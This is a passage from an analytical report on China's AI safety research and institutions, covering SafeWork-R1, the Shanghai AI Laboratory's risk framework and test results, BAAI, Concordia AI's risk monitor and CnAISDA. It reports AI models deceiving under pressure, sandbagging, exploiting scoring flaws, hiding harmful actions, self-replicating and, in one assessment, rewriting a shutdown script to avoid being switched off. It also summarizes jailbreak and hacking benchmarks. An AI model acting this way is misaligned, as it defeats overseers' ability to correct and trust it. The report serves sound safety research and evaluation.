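| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level knowledge and reasoning | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 86.3% | 74.9% |

The headline claim is that SafeWork-R1 improved on its original model by an average of 46.54 per cent on safety tests. This must be a relative gain, because the original model already averaged 63.4 per cent on the four main tests. SafeWork-R1 averaged 89.2 per cent on them, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 84.1 and Claude Opus 4 at 75.3. It did this without refusing harmless requests more often, the usual way to inflate a safety score.

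The training lowered the model's IF-Eval score by more than 11 points. The researchers call this "no significant drop", but it is harder to dismiss than they suggest. If alignment means doing what users intend, it includes following instructions, so on this measure the training made the model less aligned.

Some of the evidence also comes from people and tools close to the project. Wang Yingchun and Teng Yan, who helped write FLAMES, had leading roles on SafeWork-R1. In tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless answers 90 per cent of the time over several turns of conversation, compared with 61 per cent for the original model. But the judge was the same safety verifier that had supplied rewards during training. A model trained this way can learn to give harmful answers that the verifier misses, and the researchers noticed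 that some of SafeWork-R1's harmful answers did not receive high harm scores. An independent judge would better show how much the model had improved.

The lab's researchers claimed that their model SafeWork-R1 "never" deceives users. They recruited 243 people to talk to five models, then ran the models' responses through language-analysis software. This method may identify a manipulative style, but it cannot show whether a model would lie when it had something to gain.

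The results on confidence are more persuasive. Across four tests that required searching for information, the share of answers that were both wrong and confident fell from 43 to 8 per cent, while accuracy rose from 26 to 43 per cent. Someone who asks a model about a medicine is much safer with an answer marked as uncertain than with a confident wrong one.

Logogram's main criticism is that SafeWork-R1's training does not obviously differ from the way leading language models are ordinarily trained. People who work on "safe by design" AI usually look for a different architecture or for mathematical guarantees about a system's behavior, and SafeWork-R1 has neither. Its researchers took another company's finished model and trained it further, which by Zhou's own distinction looks like making AI safe. This ordinary approach does have a practical advantage, since other developers could adopt it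 without rebuilding their models. The laboratory applied it to three more models.

Another project, SafeWork-V1, is somewhat closer to Zhou's idea. It explores formal verification of code written by AI agents, meaning mathematical proof that the code does what it should. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input, but it would apply only to the code and not to the model that wrote it.

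SafeWork-R1 is also weak evidence that safety, in the sense that matters for catastrophic risk, can keep up with capability. The researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term that includes values and trustworthiness, and their main tests measure whether a model gives harmful answers. A model could do well on all of these tests and still copy itself to another computer or hide its abilities from testers.

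### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The laboratory addresses those dangers in a separate project, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It released version 1.0 at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from these models. It takes developers through identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing, mitigation and governance.

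On its web page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory divides risks into four groups according to where the threat comes from:

- **Misuse** comes from malicious outsiders.
- **Loss of control** comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. It can be active, when a system resists its operators, or passive, when people gradually stop supervising it.
- **Accidents** come from human error or a model's misjudgment, especially in critical infrastructure, where one failure can cause many others.
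- **Systemic risks** come from a mismatch between AI and existing institutions.

The laboratory tests models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. Most concern misuse or active loss of control. None is mainly about accidents or people gradually giving up supervision, perhaps because both depend on how an organisation uses a model, which a laboratory can't test well.

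The first evaluation report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), describes how the thresholds work. Researchers consider the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that would enable the harm. They then compare the model with a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. Developers can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone they should strengthen its safeguards and control how people use it. In the red zone they should suspend development, deployment or both.

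In a cyberattack, for example, the threat source is a criminal, and the environment might be an agent with hacking tools and access to a company's network. The model could help the criminal with particular steps, which the laboratory calls "uplift", or carry out the whole attack, which it calls "autonomy". An autonomous attack would require the model to find a vulnerable computer, break in, use it to reach others, and get past the company's defences. Researchers test these abilities separately and together. A model that could break into one unprotected computer would still be far from the Beijing scientists' red line, but one that could get through a defended network without help would be much closer, and should trigger the yellow line before it reaches the red one.

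Considering the environment makes sense, because a model without internet access can do less damage than the same model with it. But developers of open-weight models don't choose the environment, so "controlled deployment" is impossible, and they have to treat a yellow result as a reason to delay or withhold the release. This gap is serious because most of China's leading models are open-weight.

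### What the tests found

Researchers at the laboratory were writing safety tests before they had a framework. SALAD-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Li Lijun, Shao Jing and others, sorts safety questions for language models into a hierarchy. Questions can show whether a chatbot will give out dangerous information, but not whether an agent can act on it. The framework evaluations therefore also test whether models can attack computers and persuade opponents.

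The laboratory lists version 1.5, from February 2026, as the current evaluation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models from American and Chinese developers, seven of them open-weight. It updates five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion.

#### Cyberattacks

Ten of the models attempted PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments. Older hacking tests often gave a model a single target that was certain to be vulnerable. PACEbench also hides vulnerable computers among secure ones, makes the model go through one computer to reach another, and puts some targets behind up-to-date firewalls. A model gets five attempts at each challenge. The overall score gives a weight of 0.2 to single targets, 0.3 to mixed groups, 0.3 to chains and 0.2 to defended targets:

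| Model | Single | Mixed | Chained | Defended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |

Most of the models did much worse once they had to find the vulnerable computer themselves. No model completed the hardest chain, which combined three vulnerabilities across two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro broke into the first computer but then lost track of the larger goal or failed to use what they had found.

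Liu and colleagues report contradictory results for defended targets. They write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but their table lists one success each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The models' overall scores include those successes, and without them Claude's would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27. The discrepancy matters because getting past a working defence is the sort of ability that a yellow line should detect. They also call Seed-OSS-36B the weakest model, although Kimi-K2 and Grok-4 scored lower.

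Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' offensive abilities were limited, but this conclusion was soon outdated. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, up from almost no progress eighteen months earlier (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The two tests are not directly comparable, but a low PACEbench score from January is weak evidence about the models released afterwards.

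The laboratory also used attacking models to improve defence. In its "Red Team vs. Blue Team" method, one agent breaks into a system and writes a report, and another uses the report to repair the fault. These repairs did not interrupt the service, whereas up to 60 per cent of the comparison fixes did.

#### Persuasion and deception

Liu and colleagues tested whether ten models could change the opinions of another AI model. The models succeeded between 82 and 99 per cent of the time, and Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rates. In a separate test of manipulating another model's vote, GPT-5.2 succeeded 65 per cent of the time and ByteDance's Doubao 94 per cent.

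The model being persuaded probably doesn't behave like a person, which makes these numbers less alarming. Liu and colleagues attribute them to a "compliance-obedience bias", since developers train models to please their users. The test may therefore measure how easily the target is persuaded as much as how persuasive the other models are. Being easily persuaded is still a danger when agents deal with each other, as Zhang Ya-Qin expects them to. The researchers trained two Qwen models on examples of people resisting persuasion, which cut the average shift in the models' opinions by 62 and 49 per cent without reducing their general abilities.

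In new experiments on how models become dishonest, Liu and colleagues mixed misleading examples into fine-tuning data. The models became dishonest about unrelated subjects too, even when only 1 to 5 per cent of the data was misleading. Reducing the share of misleading examples helped only slightly. A company that fine-tunes a model on carelessly chosen data could therefore produce a deceptive one unintentionally.

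The 2025 evaluation had tested deception more directly. Researchers found out what a model believed, put it under pressure to say something else, then asked whether it had been honest. About 83 per cent of models gave in, and larger or more capable ones were not reliably more honest. They also tested sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on purpose. They told models to aim for a particular score on a general knowledge test and checked how close they came. Models that followed instructions well were more accurate. The experiment shows that models can sandbag when told to, but not that they would choose to do so.

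#### Self-modification and self-replication

In the tests of uncontrolled AI research, agents could add to their own memories and build their own tools. Some learned to exploit flaws in the researchers' scoring, or reused unsafe tools. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. Liu and colleagues also observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that contact with other agents did not seem to make them less safe. The behavior they observed was much milder than the recursive self-improvement that Gao Wen and others discussed in Hong Kong.

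The new self-replication scenario tests whether agents will copy themselves to other machines when they have limited resources and face repeated threats of shutdown. The threats give an agent a reason to escape, so a model that copies itself in this test might not do so in ordinary use. British results suggest that this distinction matters. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute measured a rise in self-replication ability from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but saw no model try it spontaneously.

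#### How far to trust the overall verdict

The 2025 evaluation covered 18 models and all seven areas. It placed every model in the green or yellow zone and found that none had crossed a red line. Zhou's Tsinghua profile page lists the report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but does not name the institutions.

A finding that no model crossed a red line is only as reliable as the attempts to make one cross it. A skilled attacker could give a model better tools, more time or special training, so these tests probably underestimate what models can do. The finding also dates from 2025. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That platform is separate from the laboratory's evaluations, so this does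 not mean that the models had crossed the laboratory's red lines, but it is a good reason not to apply the 2025 finding to the models of late 2026.

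## How much safety research do BAAI and the other state-linked bodies produce?

Chinese researchers publish several times as many papers on frontier AI safety as they did in early 2024. Most of the leading groups are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-writes about one paper in ten. In 2023 BAAI gave the subject its most prominent platform in China, but it has published much less research of its own.

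### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI's counts are the best guide to the total. For the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. Over the last six months of that period, the average was nearly 15 a month. Concordia then looked at the last two or three authors listed on each paper, who usually guide the research, and counted a group as "key" if one of these people had at least three papers in the collection. Eleven groups qualified.

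The previous list, from October 2023, had 13 groups, even though Chinese researchers were publishing less then. The list shrank because Concordia AI raised its standard. It removed five groups that had published too little, merged two Tsinghua teams that worked under the same professor, and added four new groups.

The 2025 edition reported an average of about 26 papers a month for the year to May 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities.

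The nearly fourfold increase from 15 to 57 compares a six-month average with a single month's total. Monthly totals depend partly on when conference deadlines fall, so the real increase may be smaller. The number of key groups also depends on the threshold Concordia AI sets, as the 2024 list showed.

The 2024 count also left out a lot of relevant work. It focused on large models, so it especially undercounted interpretability research, which Chinese researchers often did on smaller systems. It also excluded work on military AI and on protecting a model's files and data from theft.

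On the other hand, it included groups that are not state-linked, such as ByteDance's Responsible AI team and a team at Microsoft Research Asia. A short paper proposing a new set of test questions also counted as much as a year-long project to train a model. Concordia AI tried to judge quality by checking the researchers' earlier honours, and found that eight of the 11 groups had a leader with a major conference award or nomination, or a place among the most cited 2 per cent in their field. That shows able people had taken up the subject, but some may have earned those honours for work unrelated to safety.

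A lack of funding elsewhere helps explain why so many of the groups are at universities. EconoTimes cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who argues that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Foreign charities cannot easily fill the gap, because they must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through its bank account. A young researcher who wants to work on alignment therefore has good reason to join a university or a state laboratory.

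### BAAI's conferences and its research

BAAI's annual conference has attracted more than 600,000 registered participants since 2019, so a safety session there can reach far more people than a technical paper. The 2023 conference included a full day on safety, but the subject was much less prominent in the official coverage of the June 2026 conference. *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026), from the state-run site China.org.cn, lists AI agents, world models, robots and "AI self-evolution" among the main topics.

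The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie spoke about AI and security, and told a BAAI security researcher that people and AI would come to understand each other better over time. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said the technique would be central to autonomous, self-improving systems. BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, had described self-improvement as a step towards catastrophe in the 2021 paper he co-wrote, but Barto was describing the next wave of advances. Safety may well have featured in the programme, which had 25 seminars, but the state media's short report did not cover it.

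BAAI also tests models on its FlagEval platform and has done red-teaming with Singapore. This work is useful, but it is mostly testing rather than research into how to make models safer.

Logogram judges that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, and the 2024 count is consistent with this. The eight groups with the strongest honours included the Shanghai AI Laboratory and teams at Fudan, Peking, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, but not BAAI.

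The best argument for giving BAAI more credit is its joint work with Peking University, where Huang is a professor. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji Jiaming, Yang Yaodong and colleagues, is the most important joint paper and won a best paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025.

Developers usually make a chatbot by pre-training a model on an enormous amount of text, then aligning it with a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. Ji and colleagues studied how well the alignment lasts when someone trains the model further. They found that models tend to go back to the behaviour they learned in pre-training, a property they called "elasticity".

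Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well needs less information to store it. Further training on a small amount of new data makes the model worse at compressing both the pre-training data and the alignment data, but by very different amounts. Roughly:

*damage to alignment ÷ damage to pre-training ≈ size of pre-training data ÷ size of alignment data*

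If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger, alignment deteriorates about 1,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

They tested the idea by training open models on good examples, such as safe answers, and then on a small number of bad ones. Performance fell quickly at first and then more slowly as the models approached their pre-trained behaviour. Models that had seen more good examples fell faster at the start. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data, which suggests that alignment may not become more durable as models grow.

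The word "resist" is a little misleading, because a model can behave this way without having any goals of its own. This is different from a model that pretends to be aligned to protect its goals. The theory relies on simplifications, and the models in the experiments were small by 2026 standards. Even so, the finding is a serious problem for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further.

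BAAI contributed to at least one excellent piece of safety research, but Peking University's researchers led it. BAAI's safety output is still small for a laboratory whose leaders have signed such strong warnings.

### Peking University's map of alignment

Peking University's group is also known for a long survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), by Ji Jiaming, Qiu Tianyi and colleagues. Its co-authors include Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Gao Wen. The survey sets out in detail the sort of research programme that Gao's 2021 paper lacked.

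Ji and colleagues argue that the risks of misalignment grow as systems become more capable. They discuss two common ways training goes wrong. One is reward hacking, as when a coding model tampers with its tests. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that happens to work in training but is wrong elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway.

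They set four objectives for alignment, which they abbreviate as RICE:

- **Robustness:** the system behaves reliably in unfamiliar situations and under attack.
- **Interpretability:** people can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- **Controllability:** people can direct it, correct it and stop it.
- **Ethicality:** it respects human values and social norms.

The survey then divides the field into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment means training a system to be aligned, using human feedback and methods that keep its behaviour stable when conditions change. Backward alignment means checking how well the training worked and governing the system accordingly. It includes safety tests, interpretability research, and rules made by governments, companies and outside bodies. The two form a cycle, because developers use the faults that testers find to decide what to fix in the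 next round of training.

This division is clearer than the Shanghai laboratory's Causal Ladder, which ranks training methods and checking methods on the same scale. The division also fits well with the later work on elasticity. If alignment wears off when a model is retrained, the model has to be tested again after each change, not just once before release.

Ethicality is the hardest of the four objectives to define, because people disagree about values. Developers can measure whether a model follows a particular list of values, but choosing the list is political. FLAMES, the Shanghai laboratory's Chinese benchmark, tests for harmony as well as harmlessness, and the official standards begin with "core socialist values".

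The cycle also assumes that developers can repeat it after a failure. This is reasonable for today's chatbots, but Gao warned in 2021 of a system that people could no longer correct after its first serious failure.

### Work from other institutes

Researchers at two institutions led by Andrew Yao have tested a claim close to his warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes their paper, which came from his institute at Tsinghua with contributors from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The researchers put 12 language models in charge of simulated crises, such as wars and pandemics, and ran 14,400 trials. Many of the models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous and more likely to deceive.

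This supports Yao, but a language model in a simulation is writing a story as well as making decisions, and war stories often include missile attacks. The experiment is better evidence that models can deceive when their aims conflict than that they would deceive in ordinary use.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu have worked on how people could supervise AI that is more capable than they are. In their method, people judge criticism of an AI's answer instead of the answer itself. Suppose an AI writes a proof that no human reviewer can follow. One critic says that a step is invalid, and a second says that the first has misread it. A person may be able to settle that narrow dispute without understanding the whole proof. In the experiments, people often found it easier to judge a critique of a critique than the original work, and were more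 accurate at it. But Concordia AI also reports that current models struggled to criticise their own work in this way, which limits the method because people do not have time to write all the critiques themselves.

Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works mainly on testing and defending models. Its 2025 paper *PandaGuard* tested 19 jailbreak methods and 12 defences across 49 language models. No defence was best in every respect, and judges often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. A developer could therefore improve its safety score just by choosing a more lenient judge. According to Concordia AI, the institute also published a tool for auditing the security of the OpenClaw agent.

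Zeng also has a more ambitious idea, which he calls "co-alignment". People would keep the final say and check AI systems from outside, while the systems developed self-awareness, reflection and empathy, so that they would care about people without being told to. This addresses his complaint that nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity. But testers would still need to distinguish real empathy from a good imitation, and the institute's work on jailbreaks shows that testers cannot yet agree on much simpler questions. Zeng's pessimism about superintelligence suggests he does not think co-alignment has solved the problem.

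### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT's first AI safety benchmark, from April 2024, covered content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. Version 2.0, from February 2026, adds AI agents and specific settings such as energy, finance and transport. Its new frontier category covers loss of control, deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields.

CAICT's published results cover much less than the list does. According to Concordia AI, the 2025 results covered only false statements ("hallucinations") and the safety of coding models, which was less than the original benchmark was supposed to cover. The initial 2026 results covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

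Ding (2026), in *ChinAI #351*, lists some of the tests companies could register for that year, including ones for the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms on which developers build models. CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July, award certificates and publicise the results. A company that wants a certificate for its smartphone has little reason to check whether its model would resist being shut down. CAICT may not have considered this urgent either, since a few months earlier it had rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

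The results CAICT does publish are still useful. In July 2025 it assessed 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". According to Concordia AI, CAICT found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Ding's *ChinAI #343* reports that all 15 models CAICT tested for hallucinations had rates above 10 per cent.

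Other results are difficult to interpret. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model gave 200 per cent more harmful output when attackers tried to manipulate it, which could mean a rise from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60. Most of the results are also anonymous, as Ding points out, so buyers cannot use them to choose a safer model and outside researchers cannot check them.

Another centre under the industry ministry began recruiting partners for a safety benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's standards already require developers to guard against 31 risks, so this is probably much the same list. If so, the ministry is putting new effort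 into older, content-centred safety work while CAICT's frontier category still has no published results.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

The most detailed regular figures on catastrophic risk come from outside the state. Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to test models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the first results.

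In each area, a model gets a capability score for what it could do and a safety score for how well it avoids doing harm. For example, one set of questions tests whether a model can fix a faulty biology experiment, and another measures how often it refuses harmful requests about biology. The risk index combines the two scores, so it goes up when a model becomes more capable and down when it becomes safer.

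A single index is easy to follow over time, but a weak model without safeguards can score about the same as a powerful model with strong ones. If both are open-weight, the powerful one is much more dangerous, because someone can remove its safeguards and keep its abilities. Separate scores for capability and safeguards are therefore more informative than the index for most Chinese models.

In the year before the launch, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, which clearly falls short of Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law that safety should improve in step with capability.

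Safeguards were poor in several areas. On one biology test, only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful requests. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 against 31 jailbreaks. On an honesty test, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning of loss of control, four models scored above 80 and nearly a third scored below 50.

According to Concordia AI's May 2026 report, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stalled. The most likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They can collect examples, reward the model for refusing them and measure how often it does. Chinese companies have had extra practice because the CAC requires them to do something similar with political questions.

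Nobody has an equally simple method for making a model honest or getting it to accept shutdown. A developer can reward a model for appearing honest, but a model that deceives well will get the same reward. Customers and regulators also notice a chatbot that explains how to make a poison much sooner than one that would mislead its testers.

In August 2026, Concordia AI reported a severalfold rise in risk indices, just after it launched version 2.0 of the platform. Models had certainly become more capable, but a new version of a test can also change the scores, so the rise does not precisely measure how much the danger grew.

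Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings. The model was less dangerous than the leading models in every area tested, and could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target on its own. But it beat human baselines on some biology tests, and could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

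The model's safeguards were weaker than these results might suggest. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which a developer puts around a model it hosts, restored between 18 and 47 points, but they are absent when someone downloads the model and runs it alone. In shutdown tests without guardrails, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent.

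The shutdown figures may be unreliable because the model often recognised that it was being tested. It may have behaved better than it otherwise would, or acted rebelliously because the scenario seemed to call for it. Concordia AI checked the logs for this and warned readers about it, which most safety reports do not do.

Few Chinese developers publish anything comparable. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others privately.

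## How did China come to have its own AI safety institute?

By 2024 several state-linked bodies in China were testing AI models, but none represented the country in technical talks with foreign governments about AI risks. In February 2025 a group of scientists and policy advisers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) to fill that role. They call it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, meaning a government-backed body that studies AI risks, tests for them or coordinates such work. CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions, and most of its known activity has been meetings.

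### The missing counterpart

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British institute planned to test, for example, whether a language model could help a novice launch a cyberattack. Singer and colleagues found from dozens of interviews that the announcements made some of China's leading AI thinkers want a Chinese counterpart.

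The first public sign of a Chinese AI safety institute came in June 2024, when BAAI's annual conference held a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western speakers. Several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about a Chinese institute in reply to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, the publisher of the 2023 pause letter. A month later, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety oversight system. Some observers took this as a hint that the leadership would support an institute, although the party's decision did not mention one.

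According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China was not among the governments that agreed there to build a network of institutes. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, China was not one of its ten members, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting as individuals.

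Observers privately gave DigiChina several possible reasons for China's absence from the network of AI safety institutes. Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, or the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not receiving an invitation, even though China could hardly join without one.

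### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

Several Chinese groups wanted to become the country's AI safety institute. One in Shanghai launched in July 2024 with a name resembling that of an AI safety institute, and Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. Singer and colleagues describe the Beijing body as a safety institute for the city government. Websites purporting to represent a Chinese institute also appeared, and rumours spread about who would lead the real one.

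Zeng had started early, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In a speech at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide presenting a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly analogous to a safety institute. DigiChina found a website with CnAISDA's Chinese name that dated from at least that month but named no people or organisations. Well into the autumn, experts in Beijing still said that China had not announced its official counterpart. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* considered it plausible that China would eventually create a single body.

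China chose a network instead, and neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor the similarly named Shanghai group became a member. But Zeng is listed among the experts on CnAISDA's website, and the Institute of Automation, where he is a professor, is a founding member. CnAISDA's Chinese name also translates to the name on his slide. It is unclear whether the founders adopted his plan or he was describing one they already shared.

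Singer and colleagues think a network suited the government because it avoided having to choose one bidder over the others. Another possibility is that no bidder was strong enough to win. Canada, France and India had already built their institutes out of existing organisations, so the approach was at least respectable.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads, and Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua organised the event. According to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), more than 60 specialists took part and over 140,000 people watched online.

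Xue chaired the event and said that CnAISDA would represent China in dialogue with safety institutes abroad. As an adviser to the State Council, he was a plausible link between foreign experts and the government. Yao brought scientific prestige and told the audience that China's safety research teams were growing. Tegmark also attended, eight months after the BAAI panel, and argued that powerful AI systems should have to meet safety standards before release, as new medicines do.

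Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, made the best case for a body like CnAISDA. He said the United Nations had limited ability to manage extreme risks such as loss of control, because managing them depended on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology. China usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the UN, so its willingness to work through safety institutes as well was a real change.

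Much of the day was about other things. The theme was "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", and a speaker from an industry ministry's laboratory described uses of AI in farming, business and health care. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said that security should create good conditions for development and not be an excuse to sacrifice it.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, introduced CnAISDA to a wider public. She spoke about it at another event in Paris. In an article for the *South China Morning Post*, she said it had government support and urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, based on research by Singer and colleagues, calls her CnAISDA's main public spokesperson. But CnAISDA's website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues published their paper in June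 2025.

### The members and the name

The eight founding members fall into three groups:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

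CCID is the surprising member. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and provides services to the military industry, but has had only a small role in international discussions of AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may advocate for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

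CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name, *Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo*, puts development (*fazhan*) first. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. This is possible, but the founders have not used the English order consistently. I-AIIG used both orders in its English report on the launch, and still wrote "Development & Safety" in March 2026. The Chinese order may simply be the familiar one, since Xi Jinping often talks about balancing development and security.

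The last word of the Chinese name, *wangluo*, also differs from the English. It means "network", which describes CnAISDA better than "association" does, and Fu Ying used "network" in her article. The founders may have avoided "network" in the official English name because the existing group of institutes was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### What the founders proposed

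At the launch, the founders presented a document with six proposals for international cooperation. They wanted the UN to be the central forum for AI governance, with safety institutes organising discussion of common risks and sharing good practices. They also called for measures against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, more spending on safety research, expert panels to assess global risks, and help for developing countries.

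CnAISDA's founders asked scientists and governments to reach a scientific consensus on red lines and to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Both ideas had appeared in the IDAIS statements, but unlike the scientists in Beijing, the founders did not list any specific red lines. They also did not say who would measure whether a model had reached a threshold, or what would happen if it had.

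The Chinese text is weaker still. It calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. This matters because a threshold lets a developer know in advance when to act, whereas anyone can issue a warning at any time and a developer can ignore it. The difference may only be due to loose translation, but Chinese officials would presumably read the Chinese version.

The most ambitious proposal was for the international community to track the most advanced AI systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". For open-weight models, that would mean acting before release. Fu Ying defended the safety of open models in the article where she announced CnAISDA, and the founders' document does not explain how to reconcile the two positions.

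### How it compares with the British institute

CnAISDA has far fewer resources than the institute that helped inspire it. The figures for CnAISDA below are from 2025:

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New body inside government | Network of eight existing institutions |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff |
| Budget | £50 million a year (about $68 million) | No budget of its own |
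| Testing | Tests frontier models for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks | Does no testing itself, though some members do |
| Legal status | Government body | Unclear, but has government support |

Before the launch, DigiChina could find no director and no clear sign that CnAISDA was a formal government office. Its website was only in English and had many broken links. There was still no Chinese version by the autumn, which suggests the founders were not trying to reach people in China.

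In a July 2025 speech, Huo Fupeng, who works under the state planning agency, became the first official to publicly confirm the government's support for CnAISDA. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had guessed that this agency might be CnAISDA's sponsor. Huo's speech fits their guess but does not prove it, and the government has not explained whom CnAISDA reports to.

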